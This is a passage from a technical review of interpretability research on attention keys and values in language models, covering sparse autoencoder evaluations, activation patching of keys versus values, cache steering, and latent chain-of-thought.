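Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested SAEs on a well-understood task, completing sentences like the earlier one in which John gives a drink to Mary. Previous work had identified 26 heads in GPT-2 small involved in this task. Some detect the repeated name, and others send a signal that directs the attention of the last heads, called name movers, away from that name. The name movers then copy the remaining name. Three attributes describe each sentence: the recipient (Mary), the giver (John) and which of the two comes first.

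From these attributes, the researchers built a reference dictionary for the queries, keys, values and weighted sums of values in the 26 heads. The feature for "the recipient is Mary" is the average vector over all sentences with Mary as the recipient, minus the average $\bar{x}$ over all sentences. Each vector is then approximately

$$x \approx \bar{x} + u_{\text{recipient}} + u_{\text{giver}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

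To change the recipient from Mary to Anna, they subtracted Mary's feature and added Anna's. They then checked whether the model gave the same answer as when they replaced the whole vector with one from a sentence about Anna.

The SAEs had no access to the attributes. For each edit, a search algorithm chose which SAE features to remove and which to add without using the features' labels. An SAE could therefore pass even if it divided the information in an unexpected way.

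| Dictionary | Active features per vector | Result of editing |
|---|---|---|
| Reference dictionary | 3 | Exchanging one feature gave the right answer in over 80% of cases |
| SAE trained on task sentences | Usually under 25 | Changing 2 to 6 features could edit the order and, to a small extent, the recipient |
| SAE trained on web text | Usually 2 to 12 | A noticeable effect often required changing 32 or more features |
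| SAE with random feature directions, trained on task sentences | Not given | About as poor as the SAE trained on web text |

The SAEs trained on web text are the most similar to those researchers normally use, but they gave no more control than random directions. This comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because the SAEs with random directions could still adapt their encoders to the task. Many of the web-text features still had labels that fitted well, and the labels were of the same kinds as those for the task SAEs. A feature can therefore have a convincing label and yet give little control over the model's behaviour. The labels were fairly permissive, though, because a web-text feature could count as representing any of up to 30 names.

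Other results suggest that the features are not arbitrary. In the name movers, value features mostly represented a particular name, while key features represented a position or a name at a position. The reference dictionary gave a similar result for one name mover in layer 10. Nearly all dot products between its query and key features were close to zero, except between features for the same attribute. This head gave lower scores to both names, so in effect it distinguished them only by their order.

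Makelov and colleagues also describe two ways in which SAEs misrepresent a vector. The first is occlusion, in which a stronger feature hides a weaker one. The queries of the layer-10 name mover contain both the recipient and the giver, and removing either has a similar effect on the answer. Yet the SAEs found a feature for almost every recipient but for at most 22 of the 216 possible givers. Larger dictionaries, more data and longer training did not help. When the researchers weakened the recipient features, the SAEs found more givers.

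The standard SAE loss may explain why a small difference in strength can matter. With the loss $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, including a feature of strength $a$ lowers the loss by $(a - \lambda/2)^2$ if $a$ is greater than $\lambda/2$. For $\lambda = 1$, the reduction is 0.25 at a strength of 1 and 0.49 at a strength of 1.2. A feature that is 20 per cent stronger therefore lowers the loss almost twice as much, even if both features are equally important to the model.

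The second failure is over-splitting. The order of the names has only two values, but the SAEs often represented it with ten or more features, each active on a small group of sentences with no apparent shared meaning. Overfitting doesn't fully explain this, because SAEs trained on different data split the attribute in similar ways. In a simulation with two clusters of points, an SAE with 1,000 features achieved a lower loss than an ideal SAE with one feature per cluster, even with unlimited data. The number of features in a dictionary is therefore not a reliable measure of how many distinctions a key contains.

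These tests cover one task in one small model, and the researchers did not tune their SAEs exhaustively. The SAEs also used the standard loss, so top-K SAEs might fail differently.

### Features from untrained models

An SAE can find readable features even in a model that has learned nothing. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* cites earlier work in which SAEs learned meaningful features from a transformer with random weights. The paper also includes its own untrained baseline for neurons in feed-forward blocks. To score each feature or neuron, a language model described it and then used the description to predict where it would be active in new text. A score of 1 means perfect prediction.

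| Units described | Gemma 2 2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Neurons, trained model | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Neurons, only the ten strongest per token | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Neurons, random weights | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Random weights already achieve most of the SAE's score, so a score of 0.78 means little without this baseline.

Random weights can produce readable features because text has structure. An untrained model still gives each token its own embedding, and a random key matrix turns different embeddings into different keys. In 128 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random vectors is typically about 0.09, so an SAE can easily separate the keys for "water" and "money". Features for individual words, like many of those in Yi-6B, could therefore appear in an untrained model.

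An SAE study of keys should include two versions of this control. The first trains the same SAE on the keys of an untrained copy of the model. The second keeps the trained model but replaces the key matrix of the head under study with a random one of the same size. The second is stricter because the trained residual stream already carries meaningful information, and a random projection preserves much of it. If the SAE finds a feature for aunts and uncles in both the real and the random projection, the feature doesn't show that the head selects this information for its keys. The same test works for values.

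This objection applies less to the difference in sparsity between keys and values. Both are computed from the same residual stream, and random key and value matrices drawn from the same distribution would give equally sparse vectors on average, at least before RoPE. A consistent difference must therefore come from training or RoPE.

Random weights also can't explain the results of causal tests. When Farrell removed the feature for "follows D" from a key, the model almost stopped predicting the correct next token, which an untrained model would not predict in the first place.

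### One head may be the wrong unit

Even a feature that affects the model may be only part of a larger computation. In attention superposition, a model spreads one attention function over several heads, much as it may spread features over overlapping directions. An SAE trained on the keys of a single head would then capture only that head's part of the function.

Anthropic researchers looked for functions that span several attention heads in an 18-layer model (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*). They trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features, each of which moves information using its own weighted combination of the heads' attention patterns. A version that restricted each feature to one head usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features more often connected unrelated tokens. This suggests that many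 functions span several heads, but the unrestricted features could also do things that no single head can, such as subtract one attention pattern from another.

The team also trained SAEs on values, joining the values of all heads in a layer into one vector. A single SAE trained on layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs combined, so the values in the two layers contain much of the same information. This doesn't necessarily mean that their heads work together, since both layers may read the same token identity from the residual stream.

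Jermyn and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues still knew of no confirmed case in a real language model where a behaviour is hard to interpret when each head is studied alone but clear when several heads are studied together.

Lorsa replaces the heads with smaller units. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained it to predict the output of each attention layer from the layer's input. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads of a layer, and 64 of them are active per token. Because each unit reads only one direction, its activation at position $i$ is a single number:

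$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,(w_v \cdot x_j)$$

One unit predicts "you" when the current word came before "you" earlier in the text, and two of the model's original heads contribute to it almost equally. He and colleagues counted how many heads are needed to account for 90 per cent of each unit. About half of the units needed one head, a quarter needed two and the rest needed three or more. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they say that only about 25 per cent of units span several heads.

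In Llama-3.1-8B, Lorsa also shows attention moving partial information. For "36+62=", three units read the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to those ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to those ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. An SAE on one head's values might find just one of these conditions and make the stored information look vaguer than it is.

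Lorsa is much less helpful for keys. Its performance dropped sharply when the researchers gave its queries and keys fewer dimensions than the original heads have, so they kept the full size and let many units share the same queries and keys. Lorsa also learns its own query and key matrices, so its keys are not the ones the model stores in its cache, and their contents would still need decoding. Fixing these matrices to the model's originals increased the unexplained variance from 11.3 to 12.4 per cent.

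The opposite problem is that one head can do several unrelated things. Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to examine heads on broad text and found that a head's behaviour there "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests". The head that joins the two tokens of a year also joins the pieces of long words and helps measure the width of a line of text, the behaviour that first drew researchers to it. Its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, so an SAE trained only on line breaks would miss the other two.

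Another head seems to attend to whatever the model is about to mention again, such as the correct option in a multiple-choice question or the next speaker in a dialogue. It had appeared to be specific to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts on which it was most active contained one. In the residual stream, features for these different kinds of content are almost at right angles, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. An SAE trained on these keys might find one general feature, and a researcher who looked only at multiple-choice questions would give it too narrow a label.

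Success on a controlled test doesn't remove this problem. One test used 185 sentences, each naming a country and listing four of its cities and one foreign city. In 98 per cent of them, a third head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other cities. On ordinary text, many of the head's strongest examples did not clearly fit this pattern, and some weren't about places.

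Researchers can now check many heads this way without building their own tools. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

### Could neurons replace the dictionary?

A third objection is that SAEs may be unnecessary because models already contain readable units. In the comparison above, SAE features scored only slightly higher than the neurons of trained feed-forward blocks, and the gap almost disappeared when only the ten strongest neurons were counted. One of the researchers, judging without knowing where each feature came from, found 15 of 50 SAE features and 14 of 50 neurons readable. About two thirds of a transcoder's features had no close counterpart among the neurons, so the transcoder had either split the neurons' functions into finer parts or introduced functions the neurons did not have.

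The case for neurons grew stronger in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description as SAEs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to explain. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, though he calls this a working hypothesis.

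Researchers still disagree about how few neurons a model needs. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to predict text almost as well as they do with all of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rises about twentyfold.

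None of this carries over directly to keys and values. A feed-forward block applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, which makes the individual neurons special. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs (1, −1). ReLU turns these into (1, 0). If we instead rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, apply ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1), so the rotation changes the computation. No such function acts on the individual coordinates of a key or value, so those coordinates have no privileged meaning.

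RoPE weakens this argument slightly for keys because it rotates coordinates in fixed pairs, but it doesn't favour either coordinate within a pair. Some key coordinates have unusually large values, but that doesn't change this, since size alone doesn't give a coordinate a meaning.

Researchers could still use neurons indirectly, to label part of a key without training an SAE. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, each neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream. Multiplying the result by a later key or value matrix gives the neuron's direct contribution to that key or value, apart from normalisation. This would leave out whatever the embedding and earlier heads contribute directly, such as the information about "Aunt" that earlier heads copy to "Sally".

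The strongest directions in $W_{QK}$, which Cho and colleagues used, are a fairer alternative to an SAE on keys. They do not depend on the choice of coordinates for queries and keys. For values, the equivalent is the strongest directions in $W_{OV}$. However, each matrix has at most as many such directions as the head has dimensions, so an SAE could still do better if a head represents more features than it has dimensions.

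### Controls for a study of keys or values

A convincing SAE study would test for each of these problems separately:

| Possible problem | Control |
|---|---|
| The features come from the text rather than from training | Train the same SAE on an untrained model, and on the trained model with a random key or value matrix |
| The model does not use the features | Remove a feature and compare the effect with removing another active feature of the same size |
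| The SAE misses or splits features | Compare it with a dictionary built from known attributes, and repeat the training with different random seeds and dictionary sizes |
| The labels fit only one task | Test them on broad text, including texts where the feature is only weakly active |
| A function spans several heads | Compare SAEs for single heads with one trained on all heads in the layer |
| A simpler description works as well | Compare the features with the strongest directions in the head's weight matrices |

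The removal test needs different measures for keys and values. For keys, the first measure is the change in attention, because the final answer may stay the same if other heads compensate. For values, it is the change in the head's output with the attention weights held fixed. Removing several related features together would also help, because an autoencoder that splits one feature into too many can make each one look unimportant.

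Makelov and colleagues come closest to this standard. They use known attributes, random directions and edits to the model, but only for one task in GPT-2 small. For keys and values in larger models, the random-matrix control would be the most useful first step because it requires no new labels and would show which features depend on what the head has learned.

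## What happens when only the keys or only the values are replaced?

Replacing keys usually has a clearly different effect from replacing values. Information that picks out the right token, such as the topic of the preceding sentence, affects the answer mostly through keys, while information that a head passes on, such as a label or a location, affects it mostly through values. These experiments replace whole vectors, so they don't need an SAE, but most use short artificial prompts.

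### The experiment step by step

The method is activation patching, restricted to keys or values:

1. The experimenter writes two prompts of the same length that differ in one respect, such as a single sentence, and have different correct answers.
2. The model runs on both prompts, and the experimenter records the keys and values. The second prompt is the donor.
3. The model runs on the first prompt again with the donor's keys at certain tokens, layers and heads, then with the donor's values, and finally with both.
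4. The experimenter measures how far each replacement moves the answer towards the donor's answer.

Within one head, let $a_j$ and $v_j$ be the original attention weights and values, and let $v'_j$ be the donor's values. Let $a'_j$ be the weights that the original query gives to the donor's keys. Replacing both keys and values changes the weighted sum by

$$\sum_j a'_j v'_j - \sum_j a_j v_j = \sum_j (a'_j - a_j)\,v_j + \sum_j a_j\,(v'_j - v_j) + \sum_j (a'_j - a_j)(v'_j - v_j)$$

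The first sum on the right side of the equation is the effect of replacing only the keys, and the second is the effect of replacing only the values. The third sum appears only when both change, so the two separate effects need not add up to the effect of replacing both.

Suppose a head gives the label token "foo" a weight of 0.8 and the label token "bar" a weight of 0.2, and their values are 1 and −1. The output is 0.6, which favours "foo". In the donor, the two tokens have swapped keys and values. Replacing only the keys or only the values gives −0.6. Replacing both gives 0.6 again, because the value for "foo" still gets a weight of 0.8. An experimenter who tried only the combined replacement could wrongly conclude that the head plays no part.

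| Keys alone | Values alone | Both | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changes | No change | Answer changes | The difference between the prompts affects where the heads read |
| No change | Answer changes | Answer changes | The difference affects what the heads read |
| Answer changes | Answer changes | Varies | The difference affects both |
| No change | No change | Answer changes | The new content matters only once attention shifts to it |
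| No change | No change | No change | These vectors don't carry the difference, or other parts of the model compensate |

These outcomes reflect differences between the two prompts, so "no change" doesn't mean the vectors store no information. If a head has to attend to the same token in both prompts, replacing the keys may have no effect, even though the head needs them to locate that token.

### Labels and sentences in a list of examples

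A language model can learn a labelling rule from examples in its prompt. If the made-up label "bar" follows every complaint and "foo" follows every compliment, the model tends to label a new complaint "bar". Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied this ability in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. A margin of 2 nats means the correct label is about seven times as likely as the other.

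To answer correctly, the model needs each example's label and the class of its sentence (complaint or compliment). Gao and Gao changed these separately. First, they swapped the two labels throughout the prompt, which reverses the correct answer. Replacing the keys and values of the label tokens in every layer reproduced the full effect of the swap, −7.18 nats in Qwen.

This result was inevitable because the prompts differ only at the label tokens, and other positions receive information about those tokens only through their keys and values. Replacing all of these keys and values makes every other position compute exactly what it computes in the donor run. The same would happen in an untrained transformer, so only narrower replacements are informative.

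In Qwen, the values of the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 carried 86 per cent of the effect, so the label's identity reaches the answer mainly through values. These layers have 72 sets of shared keys and values, and three of the sets accounted for about half of the effect.

In the second experiment, Gao and Gao kept the labels but replaced one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class. This changed the margin by −2.87 nats in Qwen, of which a replacement at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 carried −2.35. Their main text describes this as a replacement of keys, but their table of effects lists it as keys and values together. A clearer comparison comes from eight heads that attend especially strongly to the matching labels:

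| Change to the prompt | Full effect | Keys of eight heads | Values of eight heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels exchanged | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One sentence changed to the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

The values store the label and the keys store the class, although the eight heads account for only 30 and 19 per cent of the full effects, respectively. The value result is unsurprising because the label is the token itself. The class is not in the token, so earlier heads must have copied it from the sentence to the token's position. These heads resemble induction heads, except that their keys describe a whole sentence instead of one previous token.

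The keys also contain some information about the labels. Gao and Gao exchanged only the labels in the prompt, and replacing the keys still moved the margin by 0.56 nats. The shift favoured the original answer, so this information did not help to produce the new one.

A control supports the claim that the relevant information is the class. When Gao and Gao replaced a sentence with a different one of the same class and length, the margin changed by only 0.08 nats. No replacement of internal vectors from this prompt changed it by more than 0.06 nats.

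The evidence from Llama is weaker. Changing a sentence moved the margin by only −0.23 nats. The researchers replaced keys and values together, in four groups of layers. Replacing them in either of the two middle groups moved the margin by −0.15 nats, compared with −0.02 in the first group and −0.04 in the last. This suggests that Llama stores the class at the label tokens in its middle layers, but we can't tell whether it does so in keys or in values. Gao and Gao nevertheless count this as a replication of the key result.

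The label tokens also hold information about whether any label has appeared before. In Qwen, heads in layers 20 to 23 collect this information at the end of the prompt, where it makes later heads more likely to read the labels. Replacing only the values these heads read produced 93 to 100 per cent of the change in this signal, while replacing only the keys produced 3 to 10 per cent. The keys have little effect because the heads attend about equally to all label tokens.

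A key has an effect only if a query matches it. The models fail to learn some rules from examples, such as labels that depend on word parity. Gao and Gao added an artificial class signal to the residual stream, both at the labels of matching examples and at the final position, and accuracy rose from 50 to 71 per cent. Adding it in only one of the two places had almost no effect. The edit could also have altered values, but the need for the signal in both places suggests that it helped queries match keys.

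### A chain of heads in a vision-language model

Heads can also use keys and values differently at successive steps of one task. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) traced these steps in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. They showed the model strips of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?"

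The donor had a different question, a different order of shapes and different letters, so transferring each kind of information would lead to a different answer. Suppose the star is in panel 1 of the original image and contains a B, while panel 3 contains an M. In the donor image, the answer is the T in panel 3. A replacement that changes the answer to "M" has transferred the location of the answer, while one that changes it to "T" has transferred the letter itself.

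The researchers found three groups of heads that act in turn. Binding heads work at the word for the shape and find the matching panel. Relay heads carry that location to the colon after "Answer", where the model is about to reply. Gaze heads then read the letter from the panel.

| Heads | Replaced | Most common result |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Keys of the image | Looked for the shape where the donor image has it, 83.1% |
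| Binding | Values of the image | Answer unchanged, 95.4% |
| Relay | Keys of the text | Answer unchanged, 99.2% |
| Relay | Queries | Answer unchanged, 86.9% |
| Relay | Values of the text | Gave the letter at the donor's location, 87.5% |
| Gaze | Queries | Gave the letter at the donor's location, 74.0% |
| Gaze | Values of the image | Gave the donor's letter, 93.7% |

In this model, a shape's location is therefore in the keys at one step and in the values at another. The binding heads use the image keys to locate the shape, then write its location at the word for the shape. The relay heads read the location from there as a value.

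The relay heads are also necessary for the transfer. Gandikota and colleagues replaced the output of the binding heads so that the word for the shape held the donor's location, but let the relay heads read the original values. The model then gave its original answer in 99.8 per cent of cases.

Two of the null results are weaker evidence than they seem. Replacing the values read by the binding heads changed almost nothing, but the researchers think those values carry only each panel's location, which is the same in both images, so there was nothing to transfer. Replacing the relay heads' keys also had little effect, but the two questions differ only in the shape word, so the heads had to read from the same position in both runs. Replacing the keys would matter more if the shape word were in a different position in each question.

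The researchers also selected the relay heads by the effect of replacing their values, which partly guaranteed a strong value effect. Their figures come from 500 new image pairs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the selection would have left out heads that used keys to transfer the location.

Replacing the keys had a strong effect in a harder version of the task, in which several panels match and the model lists their letters from left to right. After writing each letter, the model finds that letter's panel again and continues from there. In the donor image, the last letter written had changed places with the letter in the next panel. When the binding heads at that letter used the donor's image keys, the model skipped a panel in 84.2 per cent of cases. Replacing the keys for the same number of random heads never made the model skip a panel.

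In Qwen3-VL-8B, four query heads share each set of keys, so replacing a stored key would affect all four heads. The researchers avoided this by recalculating the attention scores for one head at a time. Replacing a whole set, as Gao and Gao did for some of their value results, shows that at least one head in the group uses the vector, but not which one.

### Repairing a damaged key

In a related experiment, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026, *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*) tested induction with texts in which a name precedes a city, as in "Anna Oslo", and the name appears again later. They disrupted the layers that store information about "Anna" at the earlier "Oslo", then restored either the original key or the original value at "Oslo" in the attention layer that reads it.

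Most of the models were hybrids, in which only some layers attend to the whole text and the rest pass information along in other ways. The table shows how far the correct token's lead over a wrong one fell after the damage, and how much of that drop each repair reversed.

| Model | Loss | Recovered with the key | Recovered with the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained for the task | 4.42 | 4.42 | 0.12 |
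| Hybrid with 79 million parameters | 2.71 | 2.68 | at most 0.06 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.44 | 1.42 | 0.03 |

Restoring the key repaired almost all of the damage, so the information about the previous token affects the answer through the key. The value supplies "Oslo", but it depends mostly on the current token, and the damage hardly affected it. Experiments with SAE features on the key side of induction heads suggest the same thing.

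Cheng and colleagues also tested what happens when a head learns to match meanings. They began with a tiny model that could find a label only if the same adjective appeared again. They then retrained only the embeddings of 16 adjectives until the model could match adjectives of similar meaning, such as "pleasant" and "wonderful". The next step was to copy vectors from the retrained model into the original one:

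| Copied into the original model | Accuracy on similar adjectives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.1% |
| Values | 36.1% |
| Keys | 50.6% |
| Queries | 62.0% |
| Keys and queries | 100.0% |

Learning to match by meaning therefore changed the keys and queries, while the original values were good enough. It also caused new errors, because adjectives with similar meanings but different labels now competed for attention. Replacing these adjectives' keys with keys from an unrelated category restored the correct answer, but replacing their values did not. So a key at one token can change the answer by taking attention away from another token.

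### Moving distant keys

With RoPE, it is possible to change a key's position without changing its content. Rotating a cached key from position $p$ by a further $s - p$ steps gives the key that the same content would have at position $s$:

$$R^{\,s-p}\,(R^{\,p}\,k) = R^{\,s}\,k$$

Values don't need this change. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, moved distant keys this way in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the models could still find the keys at any position within the range used in training. According to Oskin, the exact position hardly matters because a distant query matches a key through the slowly rotating coordinates. The order of words within a distant passage was not lost, because the model had already encoded it in the passage's keys and values when it processed the passage.

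A system based on this result stores old keys and values outside the model and puts relevant ones back before the model processes a question. It retrieved a seven-digit code in at least 99 of 100 documents, at lengths from 32,000 to a million tokens. The system returns each key together with its value and chooses passages with a separate word index, so its success doesn't show what either contributes alone.

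Distant matching also seems to depend on specific words. When the question described a passage without sharing a word with it, retrieval fell from 95 per cent near the question to between 0 and 16 per cent at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The distant keys may still contain meaning that the queries can't use at that range.

Errors in position can reduce accuracy. In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) joined two caches, each computed separately and starting at position 0. Accuracy on questions that combine two facts fell from 84.0 to 78.0 per cent. But the model had also processed the second text without access to the first, so the key positions may explain only part of the drop.

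Oskin reports that a wrong value is worse than no value. Gao and Gao found the same at the first token of a prompt, which many heads attend to when nothing else matches. In prompts where no label was repeated, zeroing the value that other positions read from this token lowered the margin by up to 0.50 nats, while replacing it with the value from another prompt lowered the margin by 1.50 nats. So although heads use this position as a default, the value they read there still affects the answer.

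### What replacement adds to sparse autoencoders

In the labelling task, SAEs might find features for the label in both keys and values, since replacing either changes the margin. But only the replacements show that the label reaches the answer through the values. The replacements also don't rely on an SAE's dictionary, so missing or split features don't affect them.

However, replacement swaps the whole vector, so if replacing a key changes the answer, any difference between the two keys could be responsible. The control with a different sentence of the same class narrows down the cause, but researchers have to think of each such control in advance. An SAE can suggest distinctions nobody thought to test. The most precise experiments combine both methods by changing one feature on the key side only, as Farrell did for induction.

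These tests also depend heavily on hand-built tasks. The prompts must line up token by token, and the one difference between them must have a known effect on the answer. Gandikota and colleagues kept only pairs that the model answered correctly and for which every possible outcome gave a different letter. Natural text rarely contains such pairs. The labelling study uses short sentences, two classes and at most twelve examples, and it reports separate figures for keys and values for only one model.

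Replacing the image values read by the gaze heads transferred single letters from the donor in 93.7 per cent of cases. When each panel instead contained a three-letter word and the question asked for that word, the same replacement produced the donor's word in only 1.4 per cent of cases. The binding and relay heads still worked, so the model's method for finding a place in the image may generalise better than its method for reading what is there.

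### Adding vectors to the cache

Researchers have also edited keys and values to change how a model behaves, a method known as cache steering. It works with ordinary tasks because the prompts don't have to line up exactly. Pustovit recorded the caches of matched code examples, one careful and one careless, and added the difference between their values to the cache of a new prompt:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha\,(V_{\text{careful}} - V_{\text{careless}}), \qquad K_{\text{new}} = K$$

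The models then wrote code for 15 tasks. The scores below, out of 9, count defensive habits such as handling errors, and "valid" is the share of answers with correct syntax.

| Strength $\alpha$ | Score, Qwen3-8B | Score, Llama-3.1-8B | Valid, Qwen3-8B | Valid, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.47 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 1.13 | 2.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 1.60 | 2.47 | 100% | 100% |
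| 2.0 | 1.93 | 2.33 | 100% | 100% |
| 3.0 | 0.40 | 1.93 | 20% | 100% |
| 7.0 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 27% |

Moderate edits to values made both models more careful. Putting the examples in the prompt worked better, with scores of 3.67 and 3.80. Editing values in only the middle third of the layers gave the full improvement in Qwen and 80 per cent of it in Llama, while editing the last third did almost nothing.

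Strong edits also interfere with other information in the cache. In a separate test, Pustovit gave Qwen3-8B facts through the cache while using values to make its style more formal. The share of correct answers stayed at 72 to 73 per cent up to a strength of 0.7 but fell to 40.5 per cent at 2.0.

The same arithmetic on keys failed at a much lower strength. At a strength of 1.0, where edits to values did no visible damage, it reduced coherence to 27 per cent. Pustovit gives only this one figure for keys and attributes the drop to RoPE, because adding keys from different positions mixes different rotations.

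That explanation is plausible but incomplete. If two keys come from the same position $p$, their difference is $R^{p}(k_1 - k_2)$, a correctly rotated vector that an experimenter could rotate again to fit any other position. A fair test would therefore subtract the keys before rotation or correct the rotation afterwards.

Keys would be harder to steer even without RoPE. Adding the same vector $\delta$ to every value shifts the head's output by exactly $W_O\,\delta$, wherever the head attends, because the attention weights sum to one. Adding the same vector to every unrotated key has no effect. Editing keys can work only by favouring some tokens over others, and small changes in the scores can redirect much of the attention. This fits Gupta and Li's finding that noise in keys did far more damage than equally strong noise in values.

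A model can stay coherent when its keys are edited. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) changed both keys and values to make small models reason step by step. They computed the average difference in keys and values between prompts whose examples contained reasoning and prompts whose examples gave only answers, then added it once, at a single token near the end of the prompt. They used separate strengths for keys and values, and tuned both for each model and task.

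Without random sampling, steering raised accuracy in 20 of 24 combinations of model and test. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on a test of science questions, for example, rose from 74.3 to 79.3 per cent. Steering lowered some scores, including the same model's score on arithmetic problems, which fell from 68.5 to 67.2 per cent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning in the prompt gave higher accuracy than steering in 11 of the 24 combinations.

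Belitsky and colleagues edited one token and tuned the strengths of their edits, which may be why changing the keys did less harm than in Pustovit's test. Their positive prompts contain the reasoning and are therefore longer than the negative ones, so the keys they subtracted from each other came from different positions. If their cache stored keys after rotation, as is common, then mixing rotations doesn't always destroy coherence.

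Their comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from keys, because they edited both vectors together. At a single token, a key edit can act as a volume control for the value edit. Suppose the token has 10 per cent of a head's attention and the key edit raises its score by 1. Its share becomes

$$\frac{0.1\,e}{0.1\,e + 0.9} \approx 0.23$$

so the edited value has more than twice as much influence on the output. Applying the key edit alone, the value edit alone and both together, at the same token and strengths, would show whether the key edit does anything beyond this.

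## Where are intermediate results and answers stored?

A model can pass an intermediate result to later tokens through keys, values or both, and few experiments distinguish between them. In a small model that reasons in vectors instead of words, replacing the cached values changed the result, while replacing the cached keys did not. When a model picks an answer out of a text, the key often holds a mark that helps later tokens find the answer, while the value holds the answer.

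### How a result can reach a later token

Within one position, a result stays in the residual stream, where all higher layers can use it. A later position can get the result only through attention or through the text. Attention also restricts which layers can use it, because the keys and values of layer $\ell$ come from the residual stream as the previous layer left it:

$$k_j^{(\ell)} = W_K^{(\ell)}\,x_j^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad v_j^{(\ell)} = W_V^{(\ell)}\,x_j^{(\ell-1)}$$

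Suppose a model with 32 layers works out 3 + 5 = 8 in layer 20. The 8 can appear in keys and values only from layer 21 on, so at most 12 layers can use it at later tokens. If the next step of the problem needs 20 layers, there aren't enough left to complete it.

Writing the 8 as text removes this limit, because the next token's computation starts at layer 1 with the 8 already in its input. Latent reasoning models do something similar without words by feeding the vector from the top of the network back in as the next input. An answer that the model forms at the last position needs neither method, because it goes directly from the residual stream to the output.

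CODI (Continuous Chain-of-Thought via Self-Distillation) is a method for training latent reasoning models. It trains a single network to solve problems both by writing out the steps and by producing a fixed number of latent vectors, usually six, before it answers. When the network uses latent vectors, training also pulls its internal state just before the answer towards the state it has there when it writes out the steps. After the last latent step, the model discards the final latent vector and receives a marker that ends the reasoning. The answer can then draw on the latent steps only through their cached keys and values, which makes CODI useful for studying what the cache stores.

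### Intermediate values in latent steps

One group of researchers trained a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B and tested it on 1,000 short arithmetic problems. In one problem, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 people. The intermediate values are 8 and 16, and the answer is 24. The researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an internal vector to see which token that vector makes most likely. For the third latent vector, this token was the first intermediate value, and for the fifth, it was the second. The final answer did not appear, because the written solutions used in training left out the last step.

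The intermediate values were easy to read even in problems that the model got wrong, so the researchers used patching to test whether the model relied on them. They replaced a latent vector with an average taken from other problems. Accuracy did not change when those problems had the same intermediate values, but it fell clearly when the values were different and the replaced vector was the third or fifth. Replacing the vectors after the fifth with random ones did not reduce accuracy.

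The researchers also replaced the fifth vector with an average vector for a particular wrong value, such as 20 instead of 16. The model then gave the answer that followed from the wrong value much more often than with a random vector, but still only in a minority of cases, probably because the prompt still pointed to the original answer.

In a final test, they obscured the numbers in the prompt by averaging activations over many versions of each problem. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for the unmodified model. Average latent vectors from other problems with the same intermediate values worked equally well, while averages from problems with different values didn't help. The latent vectors therefore contributed little useful information here beyond the two intermediate values.

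These tests show which steps hold the results, but not which keys or values do, because a latent vector is the input at its position and replacing it changes the keys and values there in every layer. The latent steps improved accuracy only modestly on harder problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same model scored 41.6 per cent with them and 36.7 per cent when it answered directly.

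### Step by step, or only the last steps?

A model trained with CODI doesn't always work through every step. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained small three-layer models on a task in which each step depends on the one before. The first state $s_1$ is the first input $x_1$, and each later state is

$$s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

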